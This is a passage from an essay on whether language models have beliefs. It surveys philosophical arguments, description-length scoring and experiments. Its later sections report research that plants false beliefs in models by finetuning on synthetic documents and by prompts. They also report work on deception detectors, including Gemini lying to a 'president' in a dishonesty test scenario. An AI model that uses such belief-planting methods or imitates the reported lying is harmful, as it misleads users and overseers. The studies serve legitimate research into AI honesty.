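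In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the debunking argument that many readers found in his earlier paper. He regrets writing that tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as". When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" doesn't always suit them when it would suit a person who said the same thing. He is happy to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of". This way of talking helps make sense of the rest of the conversation, and is easier than describing which strings the weights make likely.

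His remaining reservation is that a simple chatbot can't check what it says against the world. He thinks the word "belief" belongs originally to situations like one where someone looks to see whether a pot is full of water and then changes what they say. He finds the word more appropriate for systems that also take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and more still for a robot that can look into the pot. Gemini 3 did something similar when it corrected the date for Karpathy after gaining access to current information. This reservation is not about redundancy, since a robot built around a language model still predicts tokens.

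### Where the model's answers come from

A critic can accept that explanations at different levels coexist and argue instead from the model's history, which Shevlin considers a more serious threat. People often write about what they think and feel, so a model trained on their writing would produce similar descriptions whether or not they were true of the model. In an experiment at Anthropic, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a vending business and announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, although it had no body. The training text explains the announcement, and treating it as a sincere report predicts nothing that Claudius could go on to do.

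The argument is strong against a model's reports about itself, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues concede that it may well succeed against reports of conscious experience. It is much weaker against ordinary beliefs. If a model believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it got the belief from text, as most people outside Africa did. Explaining where someone got a belief doesn't show that they lack it. The evidence for the belief is also the way the model plans routes, answers questions about borders and corrects other people's mistakes, rather than its statement "I believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda".

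Goldstein and Levinstein add that human thought also involves a good deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, so an argument that these rule out understanding would apply to people too. They also point to abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, such as learning a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Shanahan has a good answer about these abilities, which is that the model is completing a pattern of a kind common in human text. Given "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", for example, a model will probably continue "crick, crack ->" with "cruck". A critic can therefore explain learning from examples without appealing to beliefs, although word counts alone would not be enough to explain it.

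### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald develop a fuller account of language models that doesn't attribute beliefs to them, which they call bibliotechnism. It builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that these models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. A photocopied page can refer to Shakespeare because whoever wrote the original referred to him, even though the photocopier has no beliefs about him. Bibliotechnists say a language model's text gets its meaning from human text in a similar way.

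Models write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnists can explain this. They imagine a simple device that replaces every name in a sentence with a random name from human text. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from people and the device preserves the sentence's structure. Language models do something more elaborate, and reliably turn intelligible text into new intelligible text.

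The reference of new names is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody had ever called him that, the name can't have inherited its reference from human text. In a second version of the task, the model draws an original picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, so it would be naming things that didn't exist until it drew them.

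On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending it to refer to something. Anyone who thinks that GPT-4 had such an intention can apply this theory without changes. Bibliotechnists need another source for the name's reference, and Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each of four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's responses can't be the source if models without this training can also invent names.
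- Developers may have built a model only to measure how probable sentences are, with no thought of names.
- A random process might happen to produce the prompt, in which case no user intended anything.
- Readers can find information in text that has no meaning of its own. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" before wet nights, English speakers could use it to forecast the weather, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

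They regard readers as the most promising of these, but think bibliotechnists would need more theory to make this option work. Bibliotechnism therefore becomes more complicated here, while the rival view requires nothing new.

The next-token explanation is also harder to use for predicting what a model will say. Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations by how accurate they are, how many situations they cover and how easily people can derive predictions from them. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can expect it to say that Lu teaches students and reads French. The training text and the weights explain this too, but nobody can work out the answer from them by hand. Attributing beliefs helps even when the model makes something up. If it says that Lu teaches at Harvard, it will probably put Lu's office in Cambridge. Likewise, someone who thinks that GPT-4 is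 using "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre can predict that it will say she died in 1794. The claim that models pass on human text doesn't predict this by itself, because there is no human text about Marion Starlight.

One of a bibliotechnist's two good answers is to deny that the invented name refers to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this, although it means saying that seemingly meaningful text isn't meaningful. The denial doesn't weaken predictions of the model's words, which don't depend on whether those words refer.

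The other answer uses their own name-swapping device. Suppose a model writes what people have written about Robespierre but replaces his name with "Marion Starlight". This rule is short, doesn't mention intentions and also predicts the answer 1794. It works less well for the picture, because there is no earlier text to swap the name into. If the model draws a castle and calls its left tower "Brindle", a forecaster has to look at the picture and remember which tower has that name to predict what the model will say stands next to Brindle. The bibliotechnist can say that the model will answer as a person who had drawn the castle would. That predicts correctly, but only by attributing beliefs about the castle to an imaginary person.

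### The machine that looks up its answers

If belief talk predicted a system perfectly, could its mechanism still show that it had no beliefs? Block designed Blockhead, a lookup-table machine, to show that mechanism matters, although he was writing about intelligence, not belief. He imagined a "very large and clever team" of programmers with a very large grant, as Millière and Buckner recount in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The team writes one sensible response to every possible opening remark, then one to every possible reply, and so on for an hour of conversation.

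Block claims that some mechanisms are too shallow to count as intelligent, however good the behaviour they produce. He doesn't require a thinker to work as people do, though. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms differed from ours.

No one could build the machine, because its table would be too large. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table with one response for each possible 100-word conversation, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary, would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. *Understanding AI* (2024) cites a similar result by Drew McDermott, who found that the table grows so fast that a humanlike version is at best logically possible. The machine is therefore a poor model of any actual chatbot, but this doesn't answer Block's point,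 which is about what intelligence is.

Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious weakness is that the machine can't discuss what happened this morning, because the programmers finished the table before the conversation began. Block could answer that a person locked in a windowless room can't either.

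By Dennett's compression test, the machine's beliefs look real. The table is an item-by-item list, and "it believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" summarises a vast number of its entries. But a rival description is just as short. Every reply is sensible because a programmer who understood the conversation chose it, so we can predict the machine from the programmers' beliefs, as we can predict the Ruthless Queen from Roberta's. An interpretationist can therefore deny that the machine has beliefs of its own. The mechanism matters because it shows whose beliefs explain the replies. If the same table had come about by chance, there would be no programmers, and an interpretationist would probably have to accept that the machine had beliefs. A representationalist could deny that the machine has beliefs in both cases, because the entries are independent of one another, so someone could change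 one answer about Burundi and leave the others as they were.

Language models also depend on human writers, but no writer chose the answer about the castle. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that these models don't rely entirely on memorisation and a probabilistic form of table lookup. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, but someone who has learned to multiply can work it out.

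Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment in which the better description of a network changed during training. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so "it has memorised these answers" was the better description. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also did well on new sums. It had learned a general method and then lost the components that stored memorised answers. "It can add" was now the shorter and more accurate description. The researchers trained the network to predict the answer throughout, so a critic could have said at either stage that it was only predicting the next token.

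## Scoring belief descriptions against statistical ones

For the network that learned modular addition, "it can add" ended up both shorter and more accurate than the alternative, so the choice was easy. Usually the more accurate description is longer, and comparing the two requires a common unit for length and errors. Statisticians use bits for this.

### The two-part code

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain the method with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Bob already has a list of questions, and Alice wants to send him the answers. She first sends a description of whatever produced them, then the corrections Bob needs where the description misleads him. The total cost is

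L(M) − log₂ P(D | M)

As in Gładziejewski's sum, L(M) is the length of the description M in bits. P(D | M) is the probability of the actual answers D under M. The best description has the lowest total. If the answers are yes or no and M gets a fraction *p* of them wrong, the corrections take about H(*p*) bits per answer, by the same formula used for the exceptions to the bar code.

### A hundred facts in ten wordings

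In an invented example, an experimenter chooses 100 statements, such as "Balzac married in Berdychiv." She asks a model about each in ten wordings and records 1,000 yes/no answers. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits.

Suppose two forecasters predict a language model's answers about 100 facts. The first describes the model by its beliefs, using one bit per fact to state whether the model believes it. This list takes 100 bits and gets 5% of the answers wrong. The second uses text statistics, with a rule such as "the model will answer yes if the key words often occur together in the training text". This rule takes 30 bits and gets 15% of the answers wrong.

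| Description | Bits to state it | Errors | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Text-frequency rule | 30 | 15% | 610 | 640 |
| Belief list | 100 | 5% | 286 | 386 |
| Belief list and wording rule | 140 | 2% | 141 | 281 |

Both forecasters beat the plain listing, so by Dennett's test both capture a real pattern. The belief list does much better than the frequency rule, which would overtake it only if the rule's error rate fell below about 6.7%. That threshold is slightly higher than the belief list's own error rate because the frequency rule is 70 bits shorter.

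The belief list scores well because each belief covers ten answers. If the experimenter had asked about each fact only once, the list would be as long as the answers, and with its corrections it would take 129 bits, against 100 for listing the answers. With two wordings per fact, the frequency rule would still be slightly shorter than the belief list, at 152 bits against 157. With three or more, the belief list would be the shortest. A quiz that asks each question once is therefore a poor test of whether a model has beliefs.

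Counting the bits needed to state the list also guards against finding beliefs in noise. Suppose the model answered every question by tossing a coin. For each fact, a forecaster could still attribute to the model whichever answer came up more often, and the resulting list would fit about 62% of the answers. But the list and its corrections would take about 1,056 bits, more than the listing.

The last row of the table adds a third forecaster, who notices that many of the belief list's errors depend on wording. Perhaps the model tends to answer yes to anything that begins "Isn't it true that". Adding this rule to the list takes 40 bits and reduces the errors to 2%, which gives the lowest total in the table. The rule is a statistical regularity about text, but here it refines the belief description rather than replacing it.

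Statistics could also shorten the belief list. Suppose text frequencies correctly indicate 90 of the model's 100 beliefs. Alice could then send the 30-bit rule plus about 47 bits for the exceptions, instead of the 100-bit list. The frequencies would predict which beliefs the model picked up, and those beliefs would predict that it gives the same answer to a question worded ten ways.

### Background knowledge, computing time and new kinds of behaviour

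The frequency rule takes only 30 bits because Bob already has the training text, or at least the frequencies. It is common not to count information the receiver already has. Yang and colleagues don't count the inputs, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the code in which the receiver already has any chosen background information. If Alice had to tell Bob whether the key words for each fact were common or rare together, the rule's total would rise by 100 bits, from 640 to 740.

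The belief list also relies on background that isn't counted in its length, such as a knowledge of English. If Bob is given the training text without it being counted, he should arguably be given an encyclopaedia on the same terms. Alice could then follow Dennett's advice to attribute relevant truths and replace most of her list with "it believes what is in the encyclopaedia". *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a two-part code can be specified in many ways. When the comparison is so closely tied to everyday knowledge, the choice of background can determine which description scores better.

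The code also doesn't count computation. If neither training text nor computation counts, a very good description of a large enough record is the program that trained the model. Bob could run it on the text, reproduce the network and get the answers from that. By the rule of thumb that Finzi and colleagues use, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a network with 70 billion weights and ten trillion tokens of text would need about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far too much computation for predicting whether a chatbot will say "Berdychiv".

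Finzi and colleagues deal with this by considering only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, they look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average cost of the data X when P supplies the probabilities. They call the length of the winning program the data's "epiplexity", a measure of how much structure an observer with that much computing power can find. Like gliders in the Game of Life, beliefs may be the best description available to someone with a few minutes and no computer.

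*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that, as data accumulate, a two-part code eventually favours whichever description compresses the data most, however long the description itself is. In the invented example, the belief list with the wording rule leaves 0.14 bits of corrections per answer. Weights that predicted every answer exactly would leave none, but at 140 gigabytes they would give a shorter total code than the belief list only after about eight trillion answers.

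A low total on old answers doesn't guarantee success with new kinds of behaviour. A model might say in all ten wordings that Balzac married in Berdychiv, but send a user who wants to visit the site of the wedding to Paris. The prequential code is a partial remedy. The forecaster predicts each batch of data before seeing it and revises the description afterwards. The total is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities given in advance, so fitting old data well doesn't reduce it by itself. Yang and colleagues found that a quantity derived from this code had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse image-recognition networks did on new images than on their training images. But the new images were of the same kind as the old ones. An experimenter should test a belief attribution more severely by making the later batches different in kind, for example by moving from quiz questions to travel bookings.

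In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent's actions, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in an unfamiliar environment. Predictions based on past behaviour alone cannot be more precise than these bounds.

### Agents and devices

Two published measures quantify the intentional stance, though both measure goals more directly than beliefs. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to describe a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device description states how the system reacts, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description states a goal and predicts the actions that best achieve it.

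Each kind covers many possible descriptions. Orseau and colleagues average the probabilities that all the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, with more weight on some than on others, and call the result M_d. They do the same for agent descriptions to get M_g. If an agent and a device are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

One weighting gives a description of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Multiplying this weight by the probability the description assigns to the behaviour, then taking −log₂ of the product, gives ℓ plus the number of bits needed for the corrections, which is the length of the two-part code.

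They tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different sets of reactions. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for some wrong moves. Lower scores are better, and the scores below are in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

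| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking a long route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The triangle that went to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but it still looked more like an agent, because a system that only reacted would have been unlikely to get there.

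For the random walk, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, even though neither description is any better than the bit map. The bit map lists all 100 moves, with four options each, and takes only 138.63 nats. The formula compares only the two descriptions with each other, so 92% means only that the device description is less bad. A high probability that a language model is a believer would be just as uninformative unless the belief description also beat the bit map.

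In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14 nats, against 64.49 for the device description. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change goals, with a small penalty for each change, its score fell to 30.30. The same scoring works for a chatbot that becomes a villain halfway through a conversation. Adding "From here on it is playing a villain" carries a small penalty if a forecaster needs it once, but the penalties add up if the description needs a new role every few answers.

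Orseau and colleagues also point out that the contrast between agents and devices almost disappears if computing time is not penalized. A device description can then include a program that plans as an agent would, for a fixed extra penalty. They suggest penalizing computing time to preserve the difference. Similarly, if a "statistical" description of a language model may contain any program, it could contain one that keeps track of beliefs. The success of that description would not be evidence against the model having beliefs.

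### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without a rival description and measure how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. They start from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps with prediction. Since real agents make mistakes, they consider every level of success that a system could have at a goal. For each level they construct the policy, or way of choosing actions, that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible. They then take the policy that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and subtract the score for guessing at random:

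MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π*(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. U is the goal, π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over the constructed policies π*. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options.

A mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8 and has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has an average of −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. In bits, the first mouse scores 0.28, which is also the number of bits per dot that knowing the bar code would save at 20% noise.

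The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested the best possible policies in a small grid where wind could blow the agent towards a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but 18.9 when any of four squares would do, because many other policies would also have succeeded and success was weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. Similarly, a correct answer is poor evidence that a model believes it if almost any continuation of the text would give that answer.

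When the goal is unknown, the measure uses whichever goal predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to represent the candidate goals. The measure doesn't penalize complicated goals, so it is less strict than the two-part code in that respect. They avoid the worst consequences by choosing in advance what the goal may be about. If a goal could be about the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably would get the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does, as the lectern "wants" to stay put. So they say it would not be very insightful to score a language model against its own text. The goal has to be about something the text affects, such as whether a program runs.

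Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score is objective. If the grid has no cheese, wandering about is as good a way for the mouse to pursue cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives that mouse zero, which is reasonable if zero means "no evidence" but not if it means "no desire for cheese". Goals also vary in how specific they are. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, which quickly makes the calculation intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept that, but the choice of model would still need a defence.

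### Why beliefs are harder to score

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure treats consistent avoidance as fully goal-directed. The mouse may dislike cheese and know where it is, or want cheese and be wrong about where it is, and its movements fit both explanations equally well. The invented quiz has the same problem. "It believes these 100 answers and is honest" predicts exactly the same data as "it believes the opposite of each and always lies", and the two descriptions are about the same length.

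Scoring beliefs therefore requires knowing or assuming the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that lets an observer who knows what certain agents want infer their models of the world from their behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers an agent's view of the world, with bounded error, even if that view is wrong. But this version of the result assumes that the agent has such a view and mostly acts on it, so it helps identify an agent's beliefs but doesn't establish that the agent has any.

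Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats beliefs more directly. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. Given such a problem and a complete description of a machine, one can check whether the machine's inner states work as beliefs about what it can't observe, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. This tests whether the interpretation is consistent, not whether it predicts better than a rival. The test is demanding for language models, whose behaviour is rarely optimal.

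### Language models in block worlds and grid worlds

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic an explicit goal, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The models could measure the blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement was noisy. Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability, so they first tested each skill alone and estimated how well the model would do if it used its skills fully. Their score is

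GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could. Most models scored below that, often because they measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so a model's score on one task helps predict how it will do on another.

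A forecaster who attributes beliefs to a model needs to make a similar correction for the model's abilities. Otherwise, errors such as ChatGPT's miscounting of letters will unfairly lower the belief description's score.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to scoring beliefs. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid shown in the prompt. They also trained a small separate network to work out from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity what the model "believed" was in each square. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but were much less accurate about walls.

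On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many of these mistakes came from a false picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

However, the true grid predicted about 87% of the moves, more than the decoded map did. A forecaster who followed Dennett's rule and assumed that the model believed the truth would have done better than one who used the decoded beliefs, without looking inside the network. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map did worse because they had reduced a blurry picture to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for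 more moves than the true grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct. The prediction "up or left" is right more often than "up", but a two-part code would include the extra bit needed to specify which move was made.

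## Experiments on whether attributed beliefs predict what models do

In the grid experiment, a forecaster who assumed that the model believed the truth made better predictions than one who used its decoded beliefs. This problem is common because capable models are right about most things people ask them, so anyone who knows the facts can predict many of their answers without learning anything about the model. Belief attribution is easier to test when the supposed belief is false, or when nobody knows the truth yet, because it then leads to predictions that known facts alone would not.

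### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, an experimenter attributes a belief to a model from one kind of behaviour, uses it to predict another kind, and checks whether the prediction is more accurate than one made without the belief. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says in a quiz that Balzac married in Paris, and later sends a traveller there to see the site of the wedding. The experimenter also needs to know how often chatbots that answered the quiz question correctly send travellers to Paris to see the site.

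In a blog post on the psychology of language models, Wilder, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that "raw predictability isn't enough", because a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. Any behaviour also fits some set of beliefs and preferences, if the set is bizarre enough. He therefore thinks that experimenters can't avoid setting a standard for how a reasonable believer would act.

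In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind propose a practical definition along these lines. They hold that a system has a belief insofar as treating it as an agent with that belief lets us predict what it does. They need a definition because they want to detect deception, and a system without beliefs can't set out to mislead anyone. Unlike Fodor, they don't require an inner representation, though they think having one might be enough.

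Their example of a dog shows why the predicted behaviour has to be of a new kind. The dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching it whine again won't show which explanation is right. If the dog keeps whining when its owner looks sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

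We know roughly what animals want, such as food, safety and mates, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. Nobody is sure what language models want, if they want anything. Most experimenters therefore give the model a task and assume that it wants to do the task well.

### Planting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false beliefs on purpose, so they knew which belief to attribute before they saw any behaviour. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, came from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. A language model writes a large number of documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, that take a falsehood for granted. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained a model further on the mixture. In most experiments they used Llama 3.3 70B and planted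 one falsehood at a time, out of a set of 24. The falsehoods were of four kinds:

| Kind of falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event that the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
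| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared these models with the original Llama and with two ways of planting a falsehood that take less computation. The first was a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. For each falsehood, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the most effective one. The second was a direct edit to the weights that store a particular fact.

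One of the planted falsehoods was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking the model about cakes, Slocum and colleagues had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model then judged whether each response fitted the falsehood or the truth.

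The models trained on documents usually acted on the falsehood in practical tasks such as writing code, unless it was egregious. The falsehood also affected their answers to the more indirect questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The persuasive prompts also worked well on these tasks, but direct edits to the weights mostly failed.

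The difference between prompts and training appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told each model that its developers had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the falsehood for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the falsehood. Models trained on documents mostly kept affirming all but the least plausible falsehoods, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Extra thinking time made little difference. In one reasoning trace, a version of Qwen noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

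Someone who had seen only the oven code would have attributed the same belief to the prompted and trained models, and would have been wrong about how the prompted model would behave in an argument. "It is going along with the prompt" predicts both that model's code and its retreat in the argument. For the trained model, the short sentence "it believes that cakes bake at 450°F" accounts for the code, the safety rules, the budget and its behavior in the argument, which is the kind of compression that Dennett's test requires.

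The results are less consistent for egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues gave it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. Neither "it believes the law" nor "it doesn't believe the law" predicts both results. A forecaster has to specify the situations in which the model relies on the law, which makes the description longer.

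A critic could object that a model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens will naturally write "450" in code for an oven. The objection is weaker for the maintenance budget, but the documents may have helped there too. Slocum and colleagues based each set on a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood was true, including its possible consequences. They also found that training on varied documents spread the falsehood further than training on paraphrases of that description. So the experiment doesn't show how much the model worked out for itself, though it does show that one belief, attributed in advance, predicts behaviour in tasks that look nothing like the documents.

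Some of the scores also look weaker when compared with the original model, which often already favoured the false version of events that happened after its training data ended. Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a world without them seemed more likely. The researchers also left out responses that the judge found ambiguous, which may make the models look more consistent than they were.

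### Facts and identities supplied in a prompt

Because training a separate model for every falsehood is slow, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever statement appeared in a marked place in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false statements, placing the relevant statement before each document, and tested it on statements that were not in the training data.

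A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the statement and never named the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 false statements raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

When the original model went along with a false statement, it almost always mentioned where the statement came from, so its low score doesn't mean that it ignored the prompt. Its behaviour fitted the belief that the prompt had told it to assume the statement was true. That belief would often lead to the same code or estimate as believing the statement itself, but the model would explain its answer differently.

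The planted beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single falsehood. The model backed down more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger raised the scores with further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They point out that this makes the scores harder to trust, because a model could learn to stop mentioning the prompt without any deeper change.

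They also found that training models on a single falsehood with the older method made them worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as fictional places and made-up minerals. Someone who predicted such a model's answers by attributing just one new false belief to it would get some of its other answers wrong.

A prompt can sometimes produce something like a belief without any training. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, another company's model. They had meant to create an example of a model lying about its identity, but Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen even when they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself. It changed its answer only when given strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or prompts designed to override its instructions. They concluded that the system prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed, in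 which case it wasn't lying.

Other prompts had no such effect. In one scenario from MASK, a set of tests for dishonesty, the model is a secret service agent and the president asks whether a hidden facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When told in MASK scenarios that it could stop role-playing, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found the MASK scenarios unconvincing, and all the models found the Qwen prompt far more plausible.

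Smith and colleagues reject the explanation that Gemini was simply obeying its system prompt, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, and neither did prompts that assigned it a fictional character. This is good evidence that Gemini responds differently to a plausible claim than to an invitation to pretend. It is weaker evidence of belief, because developers often give a model a new name and want it to keep that name, so training may have taught Gemini to stick to identities that look genuine. A task that depends on the identity without mentioning it, such as choosing whose technical manual to consult about its own settings, could help separate the two explanations.

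Smith and colleagues conclude that the beliefs of language models depend on context far more than those of people or animals. This makes prediction harder, though not impossible. Dennett's rule was to attribute the beliefs that a system's experience has made available to it, and a prompt is part of a model's experience. A forecaster could briefly add to a description of a model's beliefs that it believes plausible claims in its prompt and plays along with implausible ones. This is useful only if the forecaster can tell in advance which claims the model will find plausible.

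### Whether stated probabilities predict choices

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' answers account for their decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, with the same information about the patient, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They ran GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 patients in each and five repetitions.

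If the stated probability is what the model really believes, it should include everything the model has picked up about the patient that bears on the decision. Once we know the probability, the decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill:

P(ill | stated probability, decision) = P(ill | stated probability)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, then diagnoses it in half of them. If 40% of the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease, and only 20% of the others do, the model's decisions contained information that its stated probability left out.

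All four models failed this test on all four tasks, but mostly not by much. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict the patients' true condition from the decision and the stated probability together than from the probability alone. On average, adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high effort, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Of the four tasks, heart disease had the largest average reduction, at 16%.

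They also tested whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. A model that gives a patient a higher probability of illness should be more inclined towards actions that make more sense for ill patients than for healthy ones. Decisions clearly followed this pattern in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of it, and one, Llama on the task about children with fever, went against it.

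Rewording the question affected the stronger models' answers less. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability again, explaining that they would score it by a rule that rewards honest estimates. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question, while Llama's changed considerably more. None of the models stated fully coherent probabilities, though. If a model estimates the risk for a patient's whole group and for each subgroup, the subgroup estimates should average out to the group estimate. The language models' estimates missed this target by much more than those of a simple statistical model.

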